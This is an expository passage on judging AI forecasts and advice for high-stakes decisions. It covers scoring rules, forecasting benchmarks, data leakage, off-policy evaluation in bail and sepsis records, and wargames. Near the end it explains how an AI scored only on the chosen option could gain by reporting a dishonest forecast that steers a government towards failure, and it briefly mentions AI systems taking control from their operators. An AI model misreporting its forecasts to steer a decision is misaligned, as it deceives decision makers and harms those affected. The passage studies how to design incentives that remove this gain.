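The drawback of the log score's sensitivity is that its penalty has no upper limit. A forecaster who says 0% and sees the event happen gets an infinite penalty, and no later success can repair the average. If an event forecast at one in a million happens, that miss alone adds 0.0138 to the average over 1,000 questions, about as much as the average gap between the two forecasters above. A clerk who wrongly records that the event happened could add the same amount.

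Whether the log score is too harsh on low forecasts depends on what the forecasts are for. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 3%, because zero is closer to 1%, but most governments would rather have the 3% forecast. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that the log score gives better scores to forecasts that err on the side of caution. If the true chance is 10%, forecasts of 5% and 15% have the same expected Brier score, but on the log score the expected penalty for forecasting 5% instead of 10% is about twice the penalty for forecasting 15%.

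### A score that rewarded being contrary

Seismologists routinely deal with these problems because large earthquakes are rare in any one place. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, studied how to compare forecasts that give the probability of an earthquake in each small cell of a region. In one calculation, they compared two forecasts over 10,000 cells, one giving each cell a probability of 0.1% and the other a third of that. They named a winner only if a 95% confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero.

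When the 0.1% forecast was correct, the Brier score favored it in only 21% of tests and the log score in 30%. Most of the remaining tests favored neither forecast, and just 0.05% favored the wrong one. Serafini and colleagues recommend doing this calculation before any outcomes arrive. A ministry could use it to check whether a year of forecasts could distinguish between two AI systems. The calculation assumes that cells are independent, but earthquakes cluster, as do wars and financial crises.

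They mainly criticized the parimutuel gambling score, which an international project for testing earthquake forecasts had used in its rankings. The score treats forecasters as gamblers who share a pot. Each forecaster's reward is the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the group's average probability for it, minus 1.

When two forecasters compete directly, this score is proper and on average ranks them as the Brier score does. With three or more, it can reward a wrong forecast more than a correct one. Suppose a third forecaster, who says 3%, joins the two from the attack example. The group's average is then about 1.4%, above the true 1%. The expected reward is 0.0034 for the forecaster who says 0.1%, 0.0010 for the one who says 1%, and −0.0044 for the one who says 3%. The forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten beats the one who is exactly right because the score rewards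 forecasting below a group average that is too high.

The bias is also large when evaluators compare each forecast with a reference model instead of directly with its rivals. In the example with 10,000 cells, Serafini and colleagues used a reference forecast five times too high. The gambling score then picked the correct forecast less than 0.01% of the time and the one that was three times too low 33% of the time.

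### Grading only after disasters

An evaluator can also spoil a proper score by choosing which forecasts to grade. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate people's tendency to examine forecasts only after something terrible has happened.

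A forecaster who expects to be scored only after a disaster does best by always predicting one. After an attack, a forecaster who said 100% gets a Brier penalty of zero, while one who correctly put the chance at 1% gets a penalty of 0.98. The score leaves out the many days without an attack, when the first forecaster was badly wrong.

Lerch and colleagues simulated the problem with a quantity that a skilled forecaster can only partly predict. An "extremist" made the same forecasts but added a large constant to every one. Over all 10,000 cases, the skilled forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with the skilled forecaster's 1.35.

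Real economic forecasts showed a similar reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four models' forecasts of American growth between 1985 and 2011. When they scored only the worst tenth of quarters, the model with the best overall scores did worse than a simpler one. When they scored inflation forecasts only on quarters with high inflation, all four models appeared better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter.

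To keep good forecasts from looking like failures, *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping cases by what was forecast instead of by what happened. Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives a 10% chance of fighting in each of a hundred crises, and ten of them lead to fighting. An evaluator who looks only at those ten will conclude that the AI missed every war, even though fighting broke out across the full hundred as often as the AI forecast.

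Evaluators who care most about extreme outcomes can use threshold-weighted scores. Suppose an AI forecasts the number of deaths in each of many border clashes. An evaluator can turn each forecast into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there will be more than 10 deaths, more than 100 or more than 1,000, and give each answer a Brier score. Adding up the scores over every threshold gives the continuous ranked probability score. The weighted version counts only the high thresholds, or counts them more heavily. The evaluator still scores every clash, including those in which nobody died, so an AI that always predicts a massacre is penalized whenever one doesn't happen. In the simulation, a version that counted only thresholds in the top 5% gave the skilled forecaster a penalty of 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

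The weighting keeps the score proper, but it can't make up for a lack of extreme events in the record. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary scores at distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones. If no outcome in the test passes the threshold, the forecaster who gave extreme outcomes the lower probability gets the better score, regardless of who was right. On a record without a nuclear war, the AI that considers nuclear war least likely will therefore score best. More data of the same kind need not solve this. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any forecast of a numerical quantity, there is another with almost the same expected score but a different pattern of extreme outcomes.

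### How well AI systems forecast now

The usual human standard is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Its "dataset" questions come from regularly updated data on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. Its "market" questions come from public forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events.

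The gap between AI systems and superforecasters has closed quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model in the sample, GPT-4.5, averaged a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

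Results from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, are similar. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. The professionals still took the top four places when bots and professionals competed individually. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots were first, fourth and fifth in the separate Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

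Some of the comparison with superforecasters rests on old data. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the institute adjusts for question difficulty to compare their scores with those of newer systems. It says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that a human baseline that is no longer updated cannot establish that AI systems match superforecasters. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the weakness too.

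Market questions look closest to the judgment that a government would need, but AI systems often receive the current market price along with the question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5 had submitted the exact market figure for 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares 527 forecasters with the market price. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price and none reliably beat it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect the market's judgment as much as the AI's. The AI would have no market price to use for a question about a freighter that only one government's intelligence service knows about.

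ForecastBench sorts its questions by source, not by rarity or stakes, so readers can't tell from its results how many concerned rare or dangerous events. Good Judgment adds that the questions resolved by spring 2026 were mostly short-term ones and dataset questions. Even on a test made up entirely of rare events, the average Brier score could hide a serious error. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true probability is 1% loses only 0.000081 per question on average. The superforecasters' former lead of 0.017, which the institute described as about a year of AI progress, was about 200 times as large. An AI could therefore underestimate every 1% danger tenfold and still be statistically indistinguishable from the best human forecasters.

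### When the answers leak into the test

Waiting for events to happen takes time, and large wars are too rare to wait for. Developers therefore also test models on past events by telling the model to forecast as if it were an earlier date. These tests work only if the model has no information from after that date.

Information can leak in several ways. The model may have read about the outcome in training, particularly if its developers are mistaken about when its training data end. If it can search the web, it may find a page with an old date but newer text, or one that the search engine has misdated. The question can also hint at the answer, because people who write questions about the past are more likely to ask about an invasion that happened than about one of the many that didn't.

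*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such tests, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If an AI reads twenty results per question and the leaks are independent, about 28% of questions include at least one leak. Not every leak reveals the answer, but if one that does cuts the Brier score on a question from 0.11 to almost nothing, such leaks on only 3% of questions would account for the system's whole lead. The developers also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

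Leakage inflates a model's score most on rare events. Suppose that five of 500 test questions are about invasions that took place, and that the model would have given each a 1% chance without leakage. If traces of the news in its training data raise those forecasts to 60%, the average log penalty falls by 0.041, nearly three times the gap in average penalty between the forecasters who said 1% and 0.1%. The model would seem good at foreseeing surprises, but it would not have that ability in a new crisis. The ForecastBench and Metaculus results avoid this problem because their questions are about events that had not happened when the forecasts were made.

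### From many ordinary questions to one extraordinary one

Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still have to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions. A good record on ordinary questions justifies some trust because it makes it unlikely that the AI is careless with evidence or routinely overconfident. Those faults would also hurt its advice in a crisis.

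Calibration, like a failure rate, is an average, so good calibration can hide errors on the cases that matter. Suppose an AI gives each of a thousand events a 1% chance. In 950 ordinary cases the true chance was 0.5%, and in 50 military crises it was 10%. About ten of the events should happen, so the AI looks almost perfectly calibrated even though it understated the danger in the crises by a factor of ten.

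The error is hard to see when all 1,000 questions are scored together, but an evaluator can find it quickly by scoring the 50 crises separately. About five of the 50 would lead to an attack, while the AI's forecasts imply one at most. If the true chance of an attack in each crisis were 1%, five or more attacks would occur less than one time in a thousand. This method works only if the evaluator decides which questions count as crises before looking at the outcomes.

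How accurate a forecast needs to be also depends on the government's decision. If it would intercept a freighter whenever the chance of fighting is below 5%, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 1% or 0.1%. Sixty comparable crises to which the AI gave 1%, none of which led to fighting, would be enough to support "under 5%" by the zero-failure rule. If the government's limit were 0.5%, it would intercept at 0.1% but not at 1%, and sixty crises without fighting would provide almost no evidence about which figure was right.

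A forecasting record is unlikely to contain even sixty comparable crises, because forecasting platforms favour questions that have a clear answer by a fixed date and concern matters the public can follow. The government also needs two forecasts, one for intercepting the freighter and one for waiting, and it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses.

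## Estimating what would have happened if past decisions had followed the AI

Courts, hospitals and navies hold records of many thousands of past decisions. An evaluator can give an AI the information that people had at the time and ask what it would have done. The record shows how the AI's advice would have turned out only when the AI agrees with the person who decided, because otherwise the recorded result comes from an action that the AI advised against.

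Statisticians describe this gap in terms of *potential outcomes*. If a doctor can give a patient treatment A or B, Y(A) is the result that would follow A, and Y(B) is the result that would follow B. A doctor who gives A learns only Y(A). Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions people made under one way of deciding (a "policy") to try to estimate how a different policy would have done.

### Outcomes missing from bail records

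American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* whether an algorithm could make these decisions better. The decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, but the records show this only for defendants whom judges released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions select which cases have a known result.

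The missing cases are not a random sample. Suppose an algorithm would release a hundred people whom judges jailed, and an evaluator assumes they would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and criminal history. If a judge jailed one of them for threatening a witness in the courtroom, which no database records, the evaluator would wrongly count the algorithm's decision to release that person as correct.

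Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. An evaluator can start with the 90 released by the lenient judge and let the algorithm pick ten of them to jail. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are on record, so the evaluator can compare their crime rate with that of the 80 released by the stricter judge. This method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did.

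In one simulation of bail decisions, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Both figures depend partly on assumptions, because the algorithm would free some people whom judges jailed, and nobody saw what those people would have done if released. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), if judges act on information missing from the records, the data give only a range for an algorithm's performance. To get a single figure, release must depend only on recorded facts and chance, and every kind of defendant must have some chance of release.

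### Weighting the records that match the AI's choice

Importance weighting uses only the records in which people happened to do what the AI recommends. The rarer the action was, the more each such record counts. Let x be the recorded facts of a case, b(a|x) the probability that past decision makers took action a in such a case, and π(a|x) the probability that the AI would take it. Each recorded outcome gets the weight

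w = π(a|x) / b(a|x).

Since people took action a with probability b(a|x), the weighted outcomes of cases like x have the average

Σ b(a|x) × [π(a|x) / b(a|x)] × E[Y(a)|x] = Σ π(a|x) × E[Y(a)|x].

The sum runs over the possible actions, and E[Y(a)|x] is the average result of action a in cases with the same x. The b terms cancel, which leaves the average result under the AI's choices.

The derivation requires two conditions. The first, called overlap, is that people must sometimes have taken each action that the AI would choose; otherwise the formula divides by zero. The second is that the recorded facts include everything that influenced both the choice and the result. If doctors gave treatment B to patients who looked stronger, and nobody wrote down how they looked, B will appear better than it is.

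Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records in which doctors gave treatment B at random 2% of the time, and the AI always recommends B. About 20 records match, each with a weight of 1/0.02, or 50. The other 980 have a weight of zero. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision, is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = (20 × 50)² / (20 × 50²) = 20.

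If 15 of the 20 patients recovered, the estimated recovery rate under the AI is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%, which is as wide as it would be if there were only twenty records instead of a thousand.

The simplest version of the method divides the weighted total by the number of records, which can give impossible answers. If by chance 25 patients got B and 22 of them recovered, the estimate is 22 × 50 / 1,000, or 110%. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead and gives 88%, but it introduces a small bias in other settings.

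In the *direct method*, an evaluator fits a model that predicts the result of each treatment for each kind of patient, then averages its predictions for the treatments the AI would choose. The method needs no weights and uses all 1,000 records, but its estimate is only as accurate as the model.

A *doubly robust* estimate starts with the model's average prediction and adds the weighted average of its errors on matching records. Suppose the model predicts a 70% recovery rate if all 1,000 patients get B. The 20 patients who actually got B were, by chance, easier cases. The model predicts an 80% recovery rate for them, but only 75% recovered. Its predictions for these patients were five points too high, so the doubly robust estimate is 65%. Weighting alone would give 75%, because it doesn't adjust for the 20 being easier cases.

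The estimate is called doubly robust because only the outcome model or the weights need to be right. If the model is right, its errors average zero under any weights that depend only on recorded facts, and if the weights are right, the correction removes the model's average error. Protection against a bad model still depends on overlap, a condition that *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) also uses to prove that such an estimate approaches the true value. Neither the model nor the weights can be right if an important cause is missing from the records.

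Sequences of decisions leave far fewer usable records. If a patient's care involves five successive two-way choices, and the doctor has an even chance of matching the AI at each one, only 1 record in 32 matches throughout, or about 31 of the 1,000. With ten choices, only about one of the 1,000 matches.

If nobody ever gave B, no record matches and weighting provides no estimate. The direct method still produces a number, because a model can predict the result of a treatment it has no data on, but that number comes entirely from the model's assumptions. An evaluator can detect this problem by calculating the effective sample size before looking at any results. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) supports using the effective sample size to rank in advance how risky the estimates are.

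### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to evaluate an AI's high-stakes decisions this way concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a system on the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions. The system chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours and learned from a reward of 100 for each survivor and a penalty of 100 for each death.

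The system was tested on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling estimated the value of its policy at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. Patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations also had the lowest death rate.

A few months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had shown in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* how both kinds of evidence can mislead. The group, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained its own sepsis policies on a similar set of 19,275 patients, so the results concern the method and not the AI Clinician itself.

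Their test set held 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. These 25 had also stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. A policy that always chose the doctors' own most common treatment matched just 167 patients. (Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes. With unequal weights, the formula above would give even lower figures.)

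The remaining records were also unrepresentative. In one weighted estimate, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors ranked above every alternative, including the doctors' actual care. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who had received neither treatment, mostly because they were less ill.

The direct method failed in a different way, by giving the learned policy an implausibly high value of about 70 on Gottesman and colleagues' scale. The doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50 if patients stayed as long as before. A doubly robust estimate also favoured the learned policy, but a weighted estimate that did not use the direct method's model showed no advantage.

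Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between the actual and recommended doses, as the AI Clinician study did. Death rates were lowest where the gap was smallest, but the curves were similar for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the dose categories were close to zero, so the patients with small gaps were mainly those who had needed little treatment.

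They also found that the recommendations depended on apparently harmless choices in preparing the data. The learning method sorted patients into 100 groups with similar measurements. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. They advised evaluating only policies close to what doctors already do, since "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried".

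### What happened next in sepsis

Later trials give some indication of whether the AI Clinician's advice was sound. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The ARISE FLUIDS trial randomly assigned 1,000 adults with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, either to less fluid and earlier vasopressors or to more fluid and later vasopressors. According to the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand's report *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, survival after 90 days was similar in both groups, though fewer patients in the early-vasopressor group developed fluid on the lungs (0.6% compared with 5.0%). A general shift in the direction the AI Clinician recommended therefore did not save more lives, but the trial did not test its individual recommendations, which could still be better than any fixed strategy.

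In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues studied the narrower choice of when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving another vasopressor. The AI makes one yes-or-no decision an hour instead of choosing among 25 combinations of doses. They trained a rule on 3,608 patients and tested it on 10,217 more from 227 hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while doctors started it in 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the rule.

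The result was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour periods instead of one-hour periods, or when they weighted each part of the reward equally. They call for randomised trials before doctors use the rule at the bedside. One trial, University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, compares a lower and a higher threshold for adding vasopressin. It can show whether earlier use helps, but it will not test the rule. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial (VASSPR)* lists it as active but no longer recruiting.

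Eight years after the AI Clinician, *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) still calls clinical use of such systems far from reality and identifies evaluation as the main barrier. Sepsis suits these methods well because it offers tens of thousands of detailed records and a clear outcome.

### Lower limits and unrecorded causes

Before adopting a new policy, a hospital may care less about the best estimate than about a value that the policy is very likely to exceed. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed *high-confidence off-policy evaluation* for this purpose in 2015. For outcomes between 0 and 1, a standard inequality sets a 95% lower limit at

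estimate − W × √(ln 20 / 2n),

where W is the largest possible weight and n is the number of records. In the example with 1,000 records and a weight of 50, the margin is 1.94, so the estimate of 0.75 has a useless lower limit below zero. Reducing the margin to 0.10 would take about 375,000 records. Thomas and colleagues obtained tighter limits by capping very large weighted outcomes. If no outcome is negative, a cap can only lower the estimate, so the lower limit remains valid.

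Lower confidence limits lose their guarantee if an evaluator uses them to choose among models. The AI Clinician's developers built 500 models and kept the one with the highest 95% lower limit. Even if each limit is correct 95% of the time, about 25 of the 500 will be too high, and choosing the highest tends to select one of those. The developers dealt with this by testing the chosen model on a separate set of hospitals.

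A separate test set does not solve the problem of unrecorded causes, because the doctors in the new hospitals also saw things they did not write down. The assumption that no such causes matter is "rarely true", according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI tools for sepsis. No statistical test on the records can confirm this assumption. An evaluator can instead calculate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general approach, in which the evaluator sets a limit on the influence of unrecorded factors and calculates the range of values the policy could have within that limit.

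In the example, suppose the doctors' unrecorded impressions could have doubled or halved a patient's odds of getting B. The estimated odds were 1 to 49, so the true odds could have been between 2 to 49 and 1 to 98, and the correct weight between 25.5 and 99. In the worst case, the 15 patients who recovered each have a weight of 25.5 and the 5 who died each have a weight of 99, so the recovery rate is 44%. In the best case, the weights are reversed and the rate is 92%. This range is in addition to the statistical uncertainty from having only 20 patients.

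*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies a similar analysis to a sepsis simulator. One method estimated a new policy's value at 0.546 with no allowance for hidden influences. Its estimate fell to 0.454 and then 0.381 as the parameter that limits those influences rose from 1 to 2 and then 4. Another method's estimate rose before it fell. A worst-case value can't rise when the evaluator allows for more hidden influence, so some of that movement must be estimation error.

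Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46 for their vasopressin rule, which means that an unrecorded variable could explain the whole result if it were linked to both following the rule and survival by a factor of 1.46 each. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would make the result statistically insignificant. They lacked data on the source of infection and on when doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly have an influence that large.

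### Randomising who sees the AI's advice

Evaluators can avoid much of this guesswork if they plan ahead. A court may be unwilling to jail people at random, but it can randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees an AI's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to show what such an experiment can establish.

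The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple formula that scores a person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime, or committing a new violent crime. It uses age and nine facts about criminal history. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either a "signature bond", which lets the person go home without paying anything, or cash bail, which requires them to deposit money with the court first. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases and made the final decision in all of them.

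Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a crime if given a signature bond. Nobody can observe a false positive directly, which is the selective labels problem again.

Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in false positives without observing any. The share of people who would stay out of trouble with a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of them gets either a signature bond, which is a visible correct decision, or cash bail, which is a false positive. If the visible correct decisions fall by three percentage points, false positives must have risen by three points. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group:

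| Decision and result | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 570 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 290 |

The advice reduces false negatives by 10 and increases false positives by 30, so the judge makes 20 more errors with it. We can calculate this difference without knowing how many of the people given cash bail would have committed a crime. However, the method requires that the advice affect people only through the judge's decision. If a judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour, the comparison would be invalid.

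Evaluators can also use the same data to test an AI acting alone, even one that wasn't in the experiment, as long as they can run it on the recorded cases. When the AI and the judge agree, they make the same errors. When the AI recommends cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the record shows who was right. Who was right is unknown only when the AI would give a signature bond and the judge required cash.

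Suppose that among 1,000 cases the AI is harsher than the judge in 200, and that 50 of those people committed a crime after the judge let them go. Following the AI would have prevented 50 false negatives and created 150 false positives, for 100 more errors overall. Suppose the AI is also more lenient than the judge in another 50 cases. If it is right in all of them, it makes 50 more errors than the judge in total, and if it is wrong in all of them, it makes 150 more. This range is wide, but it is enough to show that the judge makes fewer errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by combining the two randomised groups. This helps because the judge gives signature bonds to somewhat different people in each group.

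The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and its results are meant to illustrate the method. The judge went against the PSA in slightly over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change either kind of error.

The PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, with no clear difference in false negatives. This makes the judge preferable if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio the results are inconclusive, and they do not favour the PSA at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues also ran Llama 3, a language model much weaker than today's best systems, on the same inputs. It was also harsher than the judge and produced many more false positives.

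They looked for cases where the PSA might still help. Under the best rule they found, the judge would see the recommendation only when the risk scores were high and the PSA had flagged a risk of violence. That rule would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point.

Their definition of an error is narrower than what a court cares about. It depends on what would happen after a signature bond and leaves out how cash bail would affect the person. If someone would commit a crime after either decision, the method counts cash bail as correct, even though it wouldn't prevent the crime. Assessing both potential outcomes together would require stronger assumptions.

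### Forecasts about two options when only one happens

Before a one-time decision, an AI may give its advice as two conditional forecasts, such as "if the navy intercepts the freighter, the chance of success is 70%" and "if it waits, the chance is 10%".

Scoring only the forecast for the option taken can reward dishonest advice, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose the AI believes interception has a 70% chance of success and waiting has a 10% chance, and the government always takes the option with the higher forecast. If the AI reports both figures honestly, the government intercepts and the AI's expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If it reports 5% for interception instead, the government waits. The AI's expected penalty is then 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and nobody scores the false 5%. The AI gets a better score by steering the government towards a 90% chance of failure, because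 that outcome is easier to predict. An AI trained on such scores could learn to do this.

Some randomisation restores the incentive to be honest. Suppose the government commits to taking the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. It then divides the penalty by the probability of the option that it took. The expected total is

0.95 × (penalty for the first option / 0.95) + 0.05 × (penalty for the second option / 0.05).

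The probabilities cancel, as in importance weighting, so the AI can no longer gain by influencing the choice. Honest reports now have an expected penalty of 0.30 (0.21 + 0.09). Reporting 5% for interception raises the penalty to about 0.72.

Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed as a way to advise organisations, have the same weakness. People trade contracts that pay out if an option succeeds, and the organiser cancels all trades on any option the decision maker rejects. A trader who has bought cheap contracts on waiting can profit only if the government waits, so they have a reason to push down the price of contracts on interception.

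Market prices can also mislead even when every trader is honest. Suppose the rival frigate has an even chance of leaving overnight. Interception has an 18% chance of leading to fighting if the frigate stays and a 2% chance if it leaves, so the risk of ordering an interception now is 10%. If traders expect the government to intercept only after the frigate has left, they will price "fighting if the navy intercepts" at 2%, far below the risk of ordering an interception now. The price would match the 10% risk if the government committed now to a lottery and honoured trades only when the lottery chose the action.

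For a government facing a possible war, the repair may be worse than the problem, because the government would have to accept some chance of taking the option it believes is more dangerous. It could lower that chance to 1%, but then the penalty would apply rarely and be 100 times its normal size, so the scores would mostly reflect luck.

### Using past crises and smaller decisions

Historical crises are the closest equivalent to a hospital's records, but there are few of them and leaders did not choose what to do at random. Suppose a government finds 30 past crises that it considers similar enough. Leaders intercepted a ship in 6 of them, and 5 of those ended peacefully. They waited in the other 24, and 18 of those ended peacefully. Crises ended peacefully more often after interception (83%) than after waiting (75%), but that may be because leaders intercepted only when they had reason to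 think the rival would back down.

The government can calculate a range for each choice from the record without guessing at the leaders' reasons. If every leader had intercepted, between 5 and 29 of the 30 crises (17% to 97%) would have ended peacefully, depending on what would have happened in the 24 where nobody intercepted. If every leader had waited, the range would be 60% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the government can't tell from the record which choice was better.

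A modest assumption can narrow them. Suppose historians agree that leaders intercepted when it was relatively safe, so that interception would have gone no better in the other 24 crises. Its success rate is then at most 83%, which still doesn't show whether intercepting or waiting is better. But if only 3 of the 6 interceptions had ended peacefully, the upper limit would be 50%, below the 60% minimum for waiting. The record would then favour waiting, although a rate based on six cases could owe a great deal to chance.

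The same calculation limits what historical crises can show about an AI. If the AI agrees with the leaders in 27 of the 30 crises, its success rate is known to within ten percentage points, provided it does not simply remember how each crisis ended. But its results can differ from the leaders' in only three crises. If it disagrees in 20, the record cannot show whether it would have done far better or far worse than they did.

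Randomisation is more practical for smaller decisions. A navy that boards merchant ships every week could show the AI's advice to the officer in charge in a random half of cases and compare error rates, as the Dane County trial did. If the advice cut the error rate from 25% to 20%, the trial would need about 1,100 boardings in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It would test whether officers identify cargoes and choose inspections better with the AI's help, but not how well the AI predicts a rival leader's reaction.

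Overlap fails completely for an action that nobody has taken. No developer has released an AI known to be capable of taking control from the people who run it, so there are no outcomes to reweight and no similar decisions where the action could be randomised. Any estimate of what would follow has to come from a model of the world, whether an explicit one or the assumptions that people build into a simulation.

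## What wargames can and cannot show about a real crisis

Nobody can sample real crises, but a government can stage a *wargame*, a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and a rule set or umpire decides the consequences. It can have some officers and diplomats play its own leaders and others play the rival's, give them the facts about the freighter, and see what they do. AI systems can replace the human players, but most of what we know about wargames comes from games between people.

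The designers of a wargame can include this freighter, this frigate and this week's politics, which the historical record does not contain. The drawback is that designers and umpires supply everything in the game except the players' choices.

### From the scenario to the report

According to War on the Rocks (2014), every wargame has a problem to solve, an environment that gives it context, players who represent the key actors, and rules about what they can do and what happens as a result. In a freighter game, the scenario would set out where the ships are and what each side's intelligence service believes. Blue, the sponsor's side, decides whether to intercept, and Red, the rival, decides how its frigate responds. Umpires work out the consequences, a step called *adjudication*, and present both sides with a new situation. After a few moves, analysts write a report.

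A wargame's scenario can settle the result before anyone plays. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a case from the US Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000. In the scenario, war was about to break out and Blue had to act very fast to avoid catastrophic losses. Under pressure from the game's directors, the small group of experts playing the national leadership made quick, aggressive decisions, so Blue struck first and won a crushing victory. The official report praised fast, networked command. Rubel, who ran the college's wargaming department and watched the game, thinks it could not support that conclusion because the national leadership's part in it was so unrealistic.

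Players may not act as they would in a real crisis. Rubel finds that they tend to take more risks than they would with real lives at stake, partly because they don't have to live with the consequences after the game. In Cold War games, Blue players often left the ships carrying their landing forces exposed and lost them. Red players may instead lose interest and stop trying to win if umpires forbid them a reasonable move in order to keep the game on course.

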